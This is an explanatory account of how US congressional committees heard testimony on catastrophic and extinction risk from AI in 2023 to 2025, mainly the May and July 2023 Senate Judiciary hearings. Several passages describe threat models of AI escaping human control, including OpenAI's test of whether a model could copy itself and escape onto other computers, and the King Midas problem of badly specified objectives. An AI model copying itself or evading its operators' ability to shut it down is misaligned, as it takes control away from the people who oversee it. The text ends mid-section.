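# How the US Congress Received Testimony on Catastrophic AI Risk, 2023 to 2025

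## How congressional hearings work and what the witnesses claimed

Between 2023 and 2025, computer scientists and the heads and former employees of artificial intelligence (AI) companies told committees of the United States Congress that advanced AI might kill very large numbers of people, or everyone. Most of this testimony concerned catastrophic risk, the chance that AI causes death or damage on a very large scale, for example through a pandemic or an attack on infrastructure. Some concerned extinction risk, the chance that AI leads to the death of all humans. Many sources call this "existential risk", a wider term that also covers permanent collapse. Members at the hearings had other worries too, above all present harms, meaning damage that people already attribute to AI, such as fraud, deepfakes (convincing fake recordings or images), bias and harm to children.

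### The public background

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and a more capable model, GPT-4, in March 2023. Later that month the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri raised the letter on May 16, 2023, at the first major Senate hearing on these systems. One of the witnesses, Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University, had signed it. He put the number of signers at about 27,000 and told the senators that the pause would apply only to systems like a future GPT-5, and that the signers wanted more research on safe AI, not a ban on research.

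On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who had testified on May 16, and Dario Amodei, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who testified on July 25. The senators at the May hearing had the pause letter and some older writings by the witnesses, but a joint declaration about extinction from the people building the systems was not available until the July hearing.

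### From the invitation to the printed record

A hearing is a meeting, usually public, at which members of a committee question witnesses. The Congressional Research Service, the nonpartisan research staff of Congress, explains in *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026) that nobody can testify without an invitation. Committee staff look for candidates and often interview them before the chair sends a formal letter of invitation. Committees generally try to hear a range of views, but they may invite one side only. If most of the minority party's members on a committee ask, they can call their own witnesses on at least one day. They seldom invoke this rule, because the two parties usually agree on the witnesses informally. Most people accept an invitation because a hearing lets them publicise their views, but Senate committees can subpoena a reluctant witness.

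The choice of witnesses shapes a hearing's transcript. Senator Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut chaired both the May and July hearings, and in May he told Altman that senators had wanted him there because he had drawn attention to the pitfalls of AI. All three July witnesses treated AI that escapes human control as a serious possibility. No sceptic testified alongside them, so the lack of rebuttal from other witnesses mostly reflects who was invited.

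Each witness files a written statement before the hearing and then speaks for a few minutes. Senate rules require the written text at least one day ahead, and committees usually ask for it 24 to 72 hours ahead, according to the Congressional Research Service's guide to witness testimony, *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026). Committees rarely limit the length of written statements. In *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), the Senate Judiciary Committee's official record of the July hearing, Bengio's spoken statement takes up about a page and his written one fourteen. Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote about short-term, medium-term and long-term risks, the last being whether autonomous systems might threaten humanity. When he spoke, he gave the long-term risks one clause and spent his time on the medium-term ones.

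Members then question the witnesses in timed rounds. House committees generally give each member five minutes; Blumenthal set seven for both of his hearings. Members commonly alternate between the parties in order of seniority, starting with the chair and the ranking member. The ranking member is the senior member of the minority party (Hawley, in both 2023 hearings). Some committees let members ask in order of arrival. Staff often draft the questions.

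After a hearing, a senator can send a witness a question for the record, which the witness answers in writing and the committee prints with the transcript. Four senators sent Altman such questions after the May hearing, including Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who is not on the attendance list. The contents pages for the July hearing list none. Most committees post witness testimony online soon after a hearing, according to the U.S. Senate's website, but the printed volume comes much later and can be very long. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), the record of the May hearing, has more than 1,480 pages. The spoken hearing fills the first 56, and a single report submitted by an outside policy group fills well over a thousand of the rest.

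Hearings do not make law. Senators use their questions to clarify testimony, build a public record and gather information for later action. They do not vote on bills during the questioning, and agreeing with a witness does not bind them or anyone else. A bill normally needs a committee vote, then a majority in both chambers for the same wording, then the president's signature. In his opening remarks in May, Senator Richard Durbin of Illinois, who chaired the full Judiciary Committee, said the committee had just unanimously approved four bills on the online abuse of children, after almost two decades without action on the problem. Those votes only sent the bills on to the full Senate.

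### What fits into seven minutes

A senator who speaks for one minute and then puts the question to all three witnesses leaves each of them two minutes to answer. Some harms are easy to describe in that time. Senator Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota said in May that her office had asked ChatGPT for a tweet about long lines at a polling place in Bloomington, and that the draft directed voters to an invented address, "1234 Elm Street". Her example took a few sentences and needed no explanation. The argument that people could lose control of an AI system takes longer. The witness has to explain how developers train such a system, why its goals may differ from what they intended, and why they could not simply switch it off, and a listener can object at each step.

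Senators at the May hearing were often short of time. Chris Coons of Delaware asked Altman whether developers should give a model a written set of values, and Altman began by explaining why OpenAI releases models at all. Coons, with two and a half minutes left, twice brought him back to the question. Lindsey Graham of South Carolina gave Altman one minute to say how AI would change warfare, then narrowed the question to whether a drone could pick its own target. Altman answered, "Sure." Hawley read out a list he had kept of the harms he had heard about, which were lost jobs, invasion of privacy, manipulation of behaviour, manipulation of opinion and damage to elections. Weapons and extinction were not on the list. Near the end of the session, which lasted almost three hours, Marcus remarked that they had "hardly talked at all about long-term risk".

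Time limits do not explain everything, because some risks can be named quickly. Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana mentioned the death of the whole human race in one sentence of his round, and a biological attack is also quick to name. Short rounds make it harder to present a claim that depends on a chain of reasoning. A member who wants to hear that reasoning has to use most of the round for it or wait for a second round.

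### Four kinds of claim

Witnesses and senators often conflated four claims: that AI could end humanity, that people could lose control of it, that people could use it to make weapons, and that human-level AI might arrive by a certain date. In 2023, these claims rested on different evidence of varying quality.

Extinction was the largest claim and had the least direct evidence. The argument for it usually starts from superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans at nearly everything, and no such system existed to study. Witnesses relied on this argument and on the concern of specialists. Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, cited Alan Turing, who warned in 1951 that we should expect machines that outstripped human powers to take control. The signatures of May 30 show that many leading researchers thought the danger worth naming, but their number does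 not measure how likely extinction is. The witnesses used the word "extinction" sparingly. None of the three who testified in July said it in his spoken opening statement, though Blumenthal had used it before they began, referring to their written testimony.

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or shut down an AI system that acts against their wishes. It could lead to extinction but need not. Russell (2023), in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, described a decade of research on how people can keep power, forever, over entities that become more powerful than humans. He called the core difficulty the King Midas problem. Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and his wish was granted literally. A machine given a badly specified objective can likewise deliver what its makers asked for instead of what they wanted.

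Russell's real-world example was social media, where he said companies had trained algorithms to maximise clicks and the algorithms had learned to do so by manipulating users and polarising societies. This supports only the half of the claim about wrong objectives doing damage, since the companies could still have switched the algorithms off. Outsiders also had trouble checking the example. Russell testified that one large platform had negotiated with his group for three years over access to data and then backed out. His argument about the newer language models was that nobody knew what objectives they had absorbed from imitating people. Two other witnesses gave more concrete signs. Altman said in May that OpenAI had looked at whether a model could copy itself and escape onto other computers, and Marcus pointed to Auto-GPT, free software that outside programmers had built to give such models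 access to the internet and to source code. Neither witness said in these examples that a system had escaped its operators.

Misuse means deliberately using AI to cause harm, for example by making a biological weapon. Amodei described a six-month study in which Anthropic and outside biosecurity experts examined whether AI could help someone misuse biology. He said that some steps in making a biological weapon require knowledge that nobody can find on Google or in textbooks, which protects the public. The AI tools of 2023 could fill in some of those steps, "albeit incompletely and unreliably", and he extrapolated that in two to three years systems might well fill in all of them. The Senate Judiciary Committee heard no firmer evidence for any of the four claims that afternoon, but Anthropic had run the study itself, and Amodei based the two-to-three-year forecast on extending a trend, not on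 anything the experts had observed.

The fourth claim concerned when AI might reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI about as capable as a human across most tasks. An early arrival would not by itself make AGI dangerous, but it would make the other claims more urgent. Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind current AI, said in July that researchers who had once expected human-level AI in decades or centuries now thought it could take a few years or a few decades. His evidence was largely surprise at how much ChatGPT had advanced, and he conceded that nobody can predict research. Russell thought language models were one part of what AGI would require. He also cited investment in AGI start-ups, which he put at roughly $10 billion a month. In May, Marcus had guessed that AGI would take fifty years.

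These claims are easy to confuse. Blumenthal said in July that everyone on the panel seemed to agree that superhuman AI was "perhaps just a couple of years away". But Amodei's estimate of two to three years was for AI that could help with biological weapons; he expected truly autonomous systems later, though perhaps not much later. Bengio told Blumenthal that superhuman AI could be a few years or a couple of decades away.

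### Five kinds of response

Members' reactions to these claims fall under five headings. The headings come from an editorial reading of the transcripts. No committee uses them, and another reader might place some exchanges differently.

- Taken up: a member repeats the claim as a serious matter and asks about it or proposes a measure against it. In July, Blumenthal described an AI that develops a pandemic virus on its own and asked whether countermeasures were within reach.
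- Recast: a member answers as though the claim concerned a different and more familiar harm. In May, Blumenthal quoted an old line of Altman's calling superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, and suggested that he "may have had in mind the effect on jobs".
- Disputed: a member or witness argues that the claim is false, unproven or harmful to act on. Marcus told the May hearing that AGI was not close, whatever the media said.
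- Mocked: a member treats the claim as a joke or as science fiction, without arguing against it. Neither 2023 hearing offers a clean example; a senator who met a warning with a quip about killer robots from the cinema, and left it there, would be one.
- Set aside: the member moves to another subject without answering. Hawley spent his first round in July on Google's stake in Anthropic and what Google might do with the technology, and said nothing about the witnesses' opening warnings of rogue AI and biological weapons.

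Kennedy came close to mockery in May when he supposed that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might use the technology to kill everyone and hurt them the whole time they were dying. The wording is comic, but he then asked each witness for specific rules, so the exchange counts as taken up. A member can also respond in more than one way in a single round. In his first July round, Blumenthal compared the witnesses' warnings to a blaring siren, said that people had to control AI, and then asked about the integrity of the 2024 election.

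### The hearings and forums

The table includes one House hearing from the summer of 2023. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023) lists its chair and witnesses. The AI Insight Forums were closed meetings for senators and, unlike hearings, had no public questioning.

| Date | Committee or event | Chair or hosts | Witnesses or guests |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 16, 2023 | Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law | Richard Blumenthal | Sam Altman (OpenAI), Gary Marcus (New York University), Christina Montgomery (IBM) |
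| June 22, 2023 | House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology | Frank Lucas | Jason Matheny (RAND), Shahin Farshchi (Lux Capital), Clement Delangue (Hugging Face), Rumman Chowdhury (Harvard), Dewey Murdick (Center for Security and Emerging Technology) |
| July 25, 2023 | Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law | Richard Blumenthal | Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Yoshua Bengio (Université de Montréal), Stuart Russell (Berkeley) |
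| Autumn 2023 | Nine AI Insight Forums | Chuck Schumer, with Mike Rounds, Martin Heinrich and Todd Young | Company heads, researchers, unions and advocacy groups |
| September 17, 2024 | Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law | Richard Blumenthal | Helen Toner (former OpenAI board member), William Saunders (formerly OpenAI), Margaret Mitchell (formerly Google), David Evan Harris (formerly Meta) |
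| May 8, 2025 | Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation | Ted Cruz | Sam Altman (OpenAI), Lisa Su (AMD), Michael Intrator (CoreWeave), Brad Smith (Microsoft) |
| June 25, 2025 | House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party | John Moolenaar | Jack Clark (Anthropic), Thomas Mahnken (Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments), Mark Beall (AI Policy Network) |

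## The May 2023 Senate hearing with Altman, Marcus and Montgomery

Blumenthal opened the hearing on May 16, 2023, by playing a recording of a voice that sounded like his. Software trained on his Senate speeches had produced the voice, and ChatGPT had written the words. He then listed harms that he said people had already seen: disinformation, housing discrimination, harassment of women, impersonation fraud and deepfakes. He said that perhaps his biggest nightmare was a new industrial revolution that would put millions of workers out of a job.

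The witnesses did not mention extinction in their opening statements either. Altman spoke of "serious risks" without describing one. Marcus, who had founded AI companies and become a critic of the field, warned of persuasive lies on a huge scale, threats to democracy, bad medical advice and criminals who create "counterfeit people". Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, named bias, misinformation and misuse. In his longer written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), Altman mentioned AGI only when describing OpenAI's mission and corporate structure. He came closest to discussing catastrophic risk in a line about testing future models for capabilities that could destabilise public safety and national security.

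### Altman's worst fear

Blumenthal spent the first part of his seven minutes on labels, like those on food, that would tell users how far to trust a model. Altman liked the idea. Blumenthal then turned to employment, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript.

Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted Altman as having said that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs, which were Blumenthal's own greatest long-term fear. He then asked Altman what his biggest nightmare was and whether he shared the concern about jobs.

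Altman answered only the question about jobs. He expected a significant effect on jobs but thought it very hard to predict. He asked the senators to think of GPT-4 as "a tool, not a creature", and said it was good at tasks rather than whole jobs. He said it would automate some jobs entirely and create better ones, and that government would have to do most of the work to soften the change. He did not say whether Blumenthal was right that he had meant jobs.

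Montgomery spoke next, about retraining. IBM had pledged to train 30 million people by 2030. Marcus, who went last, thought that AGI would eventually replace a large share of human jobs. He added, unsure whether the rules allowed it, that he did not believe Altman's worst fear was employment. Altman had never told them what it was, he said, and it was "germane to find out".

When Blumenthal invited him to respond, Altman said his worst fear was that the AI industry would "cause significant harm to the world", which could happen in many different ways. If the technology went wrong, he said, "it can go quite wrong". He did not say how it might go wrong or how many people might die. Blumenthal said he hoped other companies would follow Altman's and IBM's example. Hawley then asked whether campaigns could use language models to predict and steer voters' opinions.

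A few minutes later, Durbin cited the phrase "quite wrong" and Marcus's warning about democracy as signs of how large the challenge was. He asked which government agency could meet it, but nobody asked Altman what he had meant by "quite wrong".

The line Blumenthal quoted comes from *Machine intelligence, part 1*, a blog post Altman published in 2015, before OpenAI existed. Blumenthal quoted it accurately but gave no source or date, and the rest of the post rules out his suggestion, because Altman was writing about human extinction and did not mention employment. Altman thought other dangers, such as an engineered virus, were more certain to arrive, but that a virus was unlikely to kill every human. He argued that a superhuman machine could do that without malice. Most goals could make use of resources that people now use, so a machine that did not care about people might wipe them out while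 pursuing something else. Altman compared this to the way we kill bacteria when we wash our hands. He wrote that it "may not be possible" for humanity to survive such machines, and he thought it hard to say whether they were ten or a hundred years away.

### Kennedy's "berserk wing"

Kennedy was the only senator to describe mass death in his own words. He asked the witnesses to assume that many members of Congress did not understand AI, that their ignorance might not stop them from regulating it enthusiastically and doing damage, and that a "berserk wing" of the AI community could use the technology, "intentionally or unintentionally", to kill everyone. He then asked each witness for two or three rules they would make as king or queen for a day. Two of his three assumptions were about Congress, which suggests he was at least as worried about bad regulation as about dangerous uses of AI.

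Montgomery proposed that companies disclose their training data and their models' performance, and that the law define the highest-risk uses. Kennedy kept interrupting her to ask who would do the governing and by which rules. Her proposals would do little against someone trying to kill everyone, and she did not claim otherwise. Marcus wanted a safety review before wide release, like the Food and Drug Administration's review of medicines. He also wanted funding for safety research and an agency that could recall products. He had just said the research should cover both short-term and long-term safety when Kennedy cut him off to hear from Altman.

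Altman gave the only direct answer of the day to a claim about everyone dying. He said he would set up an agency to license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities, with the power to take the license away. He would also write safety standards aimed at Kennedy's third assumption, with specific tests that a model must pass before release. As an example, he cited OpenAI's check on whether a model could copy itself and escape. Finally, he would require audits by independent experts.

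Altman's example of a test for self-replication shifted the discussion from the dangerous people Kennedy had imagined to a dangerous model. If a model copied itself, that would not kill anyone, but its developers could no longer stop it by switching off their own machines. Altman did not explain this danger, and Kennedy did not ask about it. Kennedy asked him to send the details, then asked whether he would be qualified to administer such rules. Altman replied, "I love my current job." When Kennedy asked whether he made a lot of money, Altman said that he had no equity in OpenAI.

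In his written statement, Altman said that OpenAI had arranged a test of this kind before releasing GPT-4. The Alignment Research Center, an outside research group, made a preliminary evaluation of the model's ability to carry out certain autonomous actions. The statement did not include the result.

### Licenses for more capable models

Altman's licensing proposal was the most concrete measure against future dangers that the senators heard, and he added detail in response to their questions. In his opening statement, he suggested that the government consider licensing and testing requirements for models "above a threshold of capabilities". In the written version, he asked for "licensing or registration", safety standards that a broad range of experts would keep up to date, and international cooperation.

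Jon Ossoff of Georgia asked where the law should draw the line. Altman replied that the easiest measure was the amount of computing power used to make a model, although the threshold would have to change as algorithms became more efficient. He preferred a line based on what a model can do, which is harder to define. When Ossoff pressed him for examples, Altman named a model that can manipulate a person's behaviour or beliefs, and a model that could help create "novel biological agents". Nobody else mentioned a biological threat during the hearing. Ossoff then moved on to whether police might seek a search warrant based on an AI prediction.

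Senator Mazie Hirono of Hawaii said she could not imagine a licensing scheme broad enough for a technology with so many uses. She had been asking about harmful content, such as a fake picture of Donald Trump's arrest. Altman answered that the law could require labels on generated images. Hirono pointed out that labels do not need a licensing scheme. Altman agreed and said he wanted licenses for future systems. He said AGI might take a long time to arrive, but the government should treat its approach as seriously as it treats other very powerful technologies.

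Hirono said that AGI could bring major harms and asked Marcus what kind of regulation would suit it. He proposed requiring a safety case, in which a developer must persuade outside scientists that a product's benefits outweigh its harms before it can get a license. He gave the example of Auto-GPT, which he thought posed cybersecurity risks. Neither Hirono nor the witnesses said what the major harms from AGI would be.

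Most of the objections concerned the agency. Blumenthal, a former prosecutor and state attorney general, warned that companies would "run circles around" a regulator that lacked money and scientists, and said one could think of five failures for every success in government regulation. Hawley thought industries usually capture the agencies meant to oversee them. Altman and Marcus warned that heavy rules could shut out small companies, and Altman added that they could slow American industry and let China or another country get ahead. Blumenthal and Hawley still included licensing in the legislative framework they published later in 2023.

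### Nuclear power and social media

Six of the thirteen senators who asked questions mentioned nuclear technology, but for different reasons. In his opening remarks, Hawley asked whether AI would be more like the printing press, which spread knowledge and liberty, or the atom bomb, with its "severe, terrible" consequences. He did not say which consequences of AI he meant. His questions were about elections, advertising and lawsuits, so he used the bomb mainly to convey how important he thought AI was.

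Graham compared AI mainly to nuclear power. He said the bomb had put a cloud over humanity, but nuclear power might help with climate change, and nobody can build a reactor without a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Altman and Marcus agreed that AI needed an agency as well, and Altman agreed that it should be able to take a license away. Peter Welch of Vermont made the same comparison at the end of the first round and added independent testing. Altman called it "a great analogy".

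Altman offered his own nuclear precedent, the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites around the world. He admitted a global body for AI sounded naive. But he thought the United States could set standards that other countries would have to work with, because few companies could obtain the chips needed to train the largest models and the United States had power over those companies. Durbin and Chris Coons of Delaware also asked about international bodies, partly because Marcus had proposed an AI safety version of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Coons suggested the United Nations climate panel as another model, because it had given countries a shared account of the science even where they disagreed about policy.

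The senators drew on the institutions built around nuclear technology, but none of them used the comparison to argue that AI could kill on the scale of a nuclear war. Reactor licensing depends on engineers being able to describe how a reactor fails, and AI regulators did not have comparable knowledge. Marcus told Hirono that nobody knew how to build an AI system that understands harm "in the full breadth of its meaning".

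Nine senators mentioned social media. Blumenthal said that Congress had failed to respond adequately when those companies were growing, and that children were being harmed as a result. Durbin traced the failure to Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, the 1996 law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. He said lawmakers had wanted to give a new industry room to grow, and he did not want to repeat the mistake. Graham described a mother who complains three times to a company about an app that others are using to bully her child. She gets no answer, the child dies by suicide, and she cannot sue. Coons expected generative AI to have consequences, both good and bad, that were orders of magnitude greater than those of social media.

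The comparison with social media gave senators a strong reason to act early, since many of them had watched Congress regulate it too late. It also led them towards familiar harms, such as disinformation, addiction and the exploitation of children, and towards lawsuits as the remedy. Lawsuits follow an injury, so they could not remedy extinction. Altman resisted the comparison for a different reason, telling Klobuchar that ChatGPT was more like a single-player experience because a false tweet written with it still had to spread through other services.

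### Montgomery's case for regulating uses

Montgomery disagreed with the other two witnesses about what the law should regulate. IBM wanted "precision regulation", meaning rules for particular uses of AI and none for the technology itself. She asked for a clear definition of high-risk uses and the strictest rules where the risk to people was greatest. She also wanted companies to tell consumers when they are dealing with AI, and to conduct impact assessments showing how their systems perform on tests for bias and other effects on the public. She compared this approach to the European Union's draft AI Act, which sorts AI products by risk and bans a few uses.

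Montgomery opposed a new agency for practical reasons. Existing regulators already understood their fields, she said, and waiting for a new agency might slow action on present harms. A lender that discriminates is responsible whether it relied on software or on a person. Graham could not understand how IBM could oppose an agency for what might be "the most transformative technology maybe ever". Coons pointed out that existing agencies lacked money and legal powers, and Montgomery agreed. She answered "Oh, absolutely" when Booker asked whether she could at least imagine the need for a specialised agency.

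Hirono raised the hardest problem for IBM's proposal to regulate AI by use, which was how a regulator would tell uses apart when the same tool can write a joke or material for election fraud. Her objection is stronger for catastrophic risk. Rules for uses work when a company uses AI in hiring or lending and a regulator can inspect the result. A model that could help design a pathogen or copy itself to other computers would be dangerous before anyone declared a use for it. Montgomery did not discuss such models. She said in her opening statement that AI systems were "within our control today", which left open whether they would remain so.

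### Long-term risk and the proposed pause

In the second round of questions, Blumenthal asked Marcus how soon self-aware AI might be usable. Marcus said he had no idea, because nobody really understood what self-awareness was. He thought systems far better at improving themselves could arrive in two years or in twenty.

Blumenthal then asked which uses of AI the law should ban or restrict most tightly. Montgomery named misinformation. Marcus named medical and psychiatric advice, and then systems with internet access, which might one day order equipment or chemicals. He then said that the hearing had hardly touched on long-term risk. He did not think AI was at that stage yet, but said people would need to plan for machines with "a larger footprint on the world". Blumenthal again turned the subject to the people who use AI, replying that they had in a sense been talking about bad actors who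 use it to do harm, though he added that AI could also manipulate the manipulators.

Altman only partly agreed with Marcus. He said they had spent most of the day on current risks, "and I think that's appropriate". But he thought it was also important to discuss more capable systems, which were "maybe not super far" away. Blumenthal replied that the greater danger from such systems "may be closer than a lot of people appreciate", his strongest statement about future danger in his own words that day. Marcus added for the record that Altman's sincerity about his fears was plain to anyone sitting beside him.

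Hawley then listed five harms, which he introduced as risks of generative AI "even in its current form". That partly explains why he left out extinction. He asked whether he had missed anything and went on without waiting for an answer.

He did ask about the six-month pause. Marcus said that he took the letter he had signed "spiritually, not literally". He wanted outsiders to review the safety case before a company released a system to something like 100 million people. Altman thought the letter took the wrong approach because nobody had said what would happen after the six months. He said OpenAI had waited more than six months between training GPT-4 and releasing it, was not training GPT-5, and had no plans to start in the next six months. He preferred audits and safety standards to a pause of fixed length.

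Altman also said OpenAI saw no reason yet to worry that it would create something dangerous while training its next model, before any release. "But that may happen," he said. Customers could not have caused a danger that arose during training, so this was close to the claim that people could lose control of AI. The senators did not pursue the remark. Hawley turned to Montgomery, who doubted that a pause was practical. Hawley then proposed that Congress give injured people a right to sue AI companies in federal court.

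Other senators rejected the pause because they thought it could not work. Blumenthal said that America's adversaries were moving ahead and that the rest of the world would not wait. Booker said that nobody had the power to enforce a pause, and Marcus agreed that it was unrealistic. None of them argued that the dangers that prompted the letter were not real.

### What each senator asked about

The table lists all thirteen senators in the order they first asked questions. "Mass death" marks senators who themselves mentioned the idea that AI could kill everyone or a very large number of people, and "AGI" marks those who used the term. The subjects are an editorial summary of the transcript.

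| Senator | Main subjects | Mass death | AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal (D) | Trust labels, jobs, privacy, enforcement, high-risk uses | Yes, quoting Altman | No, but asked about self-aware AI |
| Hawley (R) | Elections, manipulation, advertising, a pause, lawsuits | No | No |
| Durbin (D) | Section 230, a new agency, international rules | No | No |
| Blackburn (R) | Musicians' rights, privacy | No | No |
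| Klobuchar (D) | Election misinformation, payment for news, transparency | No | No |
| Graham (R) | Liability, licensing, China, drones | No | No |
| Coons (D) | Values in AI models, democracy, elections, international bodies | No | No |
| Kennedy (R) | Specific rules and who would run them | Yes | No |
| Hirono (D) | Harmful content, licensing, limits of regulating uses | No | Yes |
| Padilla (D) | Languages other than English, bias, older kinds of AI | No | No |
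| Ossoff (D) | Legal definitions, predictive policing, privacy, children | No | No |
| Booker (D) | A new agency, corporate concentration | No | No |
| Welch (D) | The case for an agency and its dangers | No | No |

Of the thirteen senators, Kennedy and Blumenthal mentioned mass death and Hirono mentioned AGI. Kennedy raised the subject himself, but Blumenthal was quoting Altman, and Hirono was repeating a term Altman had just used. A looser count could include Hawley, who mentioned the atom bomb, and Graham, who mentioned a drone that chooses its own target. But Hawley did not say what AI would destroy, and Graham's example was a missile aimed at one car.

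Accounts from the same day were similar. Tech Brew's *OpenAI CEO to Congress* (2023) reported that Altman answered questions about jobs, advertising, elections, legal liability and music. Senator Josh Hawley's office headlined its press release, *Hawley Co-Chairs A.I. Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing* (2023), with election integrity and company liability.

### The written questions

Senators could also ask about extinction in their questions for the record, which had no seven-minute limit. Durbin asked about children's mental health, safeguards in general and liability. Blumenthal asked how AI companies should compensate the people whose work they use for training, and Tillis asked about copyright. Marcus (2023) answered Durbin, Blumenthal and Kennedy in *Replies to Senate Queries*. He discussed copyright, teenagers, misinformation and cybercrime, and repeated his proposals for a national agency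 and an FDA-like review, but did not mention extinction or AGI.

Montgomery (2023), in *Responses to Questions for Christina Montgomery*, again argued for precision regulation. She also qualified her testimony. At the hearing, Blumenthal had suggested that IBM's idea of a duty of care fitted Hawley's proposal for private lawsuits, and she had answered, "Yes, that's exactly right." In her responses, she wrote that IBM wanted government agencies to enforce the rules "rather than through a private right of action".

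Only Kennedy followed up on dangerous models. He asked Altman for a list of OpenAI's evaluations of dangerous capabilities and for "a specific list of tests" that a model has to pass before release, which was almost the wording Altman had used in his reply about the "berserk wing". In *Questions for the Record*, Altman (2023) enclosed the GPT-4 System Card, OpenAI's published account of the model's risks and safeguards. He directed Kennedy to several pages, including the one his written testimony cites for the Alignment Research Center's test, but did not mention self-replication in the reply itself.

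Altman wrote to Kennedy that a safety board reviewed models likely to have much greater and more novel capabilities than earlier ones, but he did not list tests that every model has to pass. OpenAI sometimes set a numerical target, such as the share of requests in a risk category that a model must refuse. At other times it judged whether its understanding of a risk had "converged" to a stable point that the company considered safe enough. Altman had told Kennedy in May that the law should demand specific tests, but by this account OpenAI's own decisions depended partly on judgement.

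Altman's reply is dated June 22, more than three weeks after he signed the one-sentence statement on extinction, which he did not mention. He again argued for licensing future models, comparing this to licensing in air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking.

### Why the claim got so little attention

Blumenthal seems to have read Altman's sentence as being about jobs, which he had named as his own nightmare that morning. Another possibility is that the senators may have avoided the subject of extinction. After Altman said that things could go quite wrong, nobody asked how, and apart from Kennedy's follow-up the written questions went no further. But Blumenthal had introduced the quotation himself, asked Altman an open question about his biggest nightmare, and called on him again when Marcus objected. He had no reason to do any of this if he wanted to keep extinction out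 of his hearing.

In 2015, Altman had written out the argument that AI could cause human extinction, and he could have summarized it for the senators in a minute. He had two chances to do so, but talked first about jobs and then about significant harm to the world. His reasons are not clear from the transcript. The head of an AI company has an obvious commercial reason not to tell senators that his industry's products might kill everyone. But Altman was also asking them to license those products, and two weeks later he signed a public statement that used the word "extinction". Another possible reason for his first answer is that he had been asked about jobs.

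Vagueness alone does not explain the lack of follow-up, because senators did not always follow up when Altman was specific. He was specific four times. Kennedy asked for details about self-replication and pursued them in writing. Hirono agreed that AGI was serious but soon returned to the uses of present tools. Ossoff changed the subject after Altman mentioned biological agents, and Hawley turned to another witness after hearing that training a model might one day be dangerous in itself. None of the four asked how the danger would arise.

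Altman's reticence explains his exchange with Blumenthal better than avoidance by the senators does, because Blumenthal asked him directly. In later rounds, Altman gave the senators several openings to discuss catastrophic risk, but they didn't pursue most of them. The short rounds may partly explain this, but they don't explain the same pattern in the written questions.

Some of the discussion had also taken place in private. Blumenthal began his remark about the growing danger with "Having talked to you privately", and Booker referred to his own conversations with Altman. Neither senator told the hearing what, if anything, Altman had said to him about extinction.

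## The July 2023 Senate hearing with Amodei, Bengio and Russell

Blumenthal's subcommittee met again on July 25, 2023, ten weeks after it heard Altman. The previous Friday, seven AI companies, including Anthropic, had made voluntary safety commitments at the White House. The Senate Judiciary Committee's printed record lists five senators as present, compared with the thirteen who had asked questions in May. Blumenthal, Hawley, Klobuchar and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee spoke during the session, which lasted two and a quarter hours. Jon Ossoff attended but did not speak.

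### Amodei on biological weapons

Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, expected that in two to three years AI might be good enough at science and engineering for people to use it for large-scale destruction. He called the long-term danger to humanity as a whole "at least potentially real", but thought it too abstract and distant for policymakers to approach directly. He suggested they address the nearer risks first, as practice for the long-term one.

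Amodei based his biological forecast on a trend and on Anthropic's six-month study, in which the models of 2023 had given only partial and unreliable help. He calculated the trend by multiplying three growth rates: the number of chips used to train a model was growing two- to fivefold a year, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and the efficiency of training algorithms was roughly doubling every year. Together, these rates imply growth of about six- to twentyfold a year.

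Amodei did not explain how that growth would supply the missing steps in making a weapon. A much larger model might fill every gap in an attacker's knowledge, or it might leave one gap that stopped the attack. The public also could not check the study. Amodei described it "at a very coarse level of detail", offered senators a private briefing, and reported that the officials he had already briefed found the results disquieting. There are good reasons to keep such research secret, but as a result the public record contains the study's conclusion without the data behind it.

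In *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific*, Casagrande (2023) wrote that his company had been working with AI developers since February 2023 to reduce the risk of biological misuse. Russell cited an experiment with students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which chatbots suggested four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour. The experiment did not test whether the students could then make a pathogen.

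In his written testimony, Amodei warned that AI might supply everything an attacker lacked unless developers built in suitable safeguards. When he spoke, he left out the condition about safeguards and went directly from the trend to many more people carrying out large-scale attacks. The condition matters because Anthropic had already added safeguards to its own models, and because a conditional forecast is harder to prove wrong.

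Amodei wanted Congress to secure the AI supply chain, from chip-making equipment to the finished models on company servers. He also asked for mandatory safety tests before release and more money for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, because the science of testing AI was at an early stage. He wrote that strict standards might slow AI development substantially and that "this may be a necessary outcome". No senator asked him about that statement, although the company he ran would have to slow down too.

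### Bengio on a machine that must not be turned off

*Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023) described three ways AI could cause major harm. People could use it as a weapon, it could fail by accident while they were using it as a tool, or they could lose control of it. Bengio thought the third could happen in as little as a few years.

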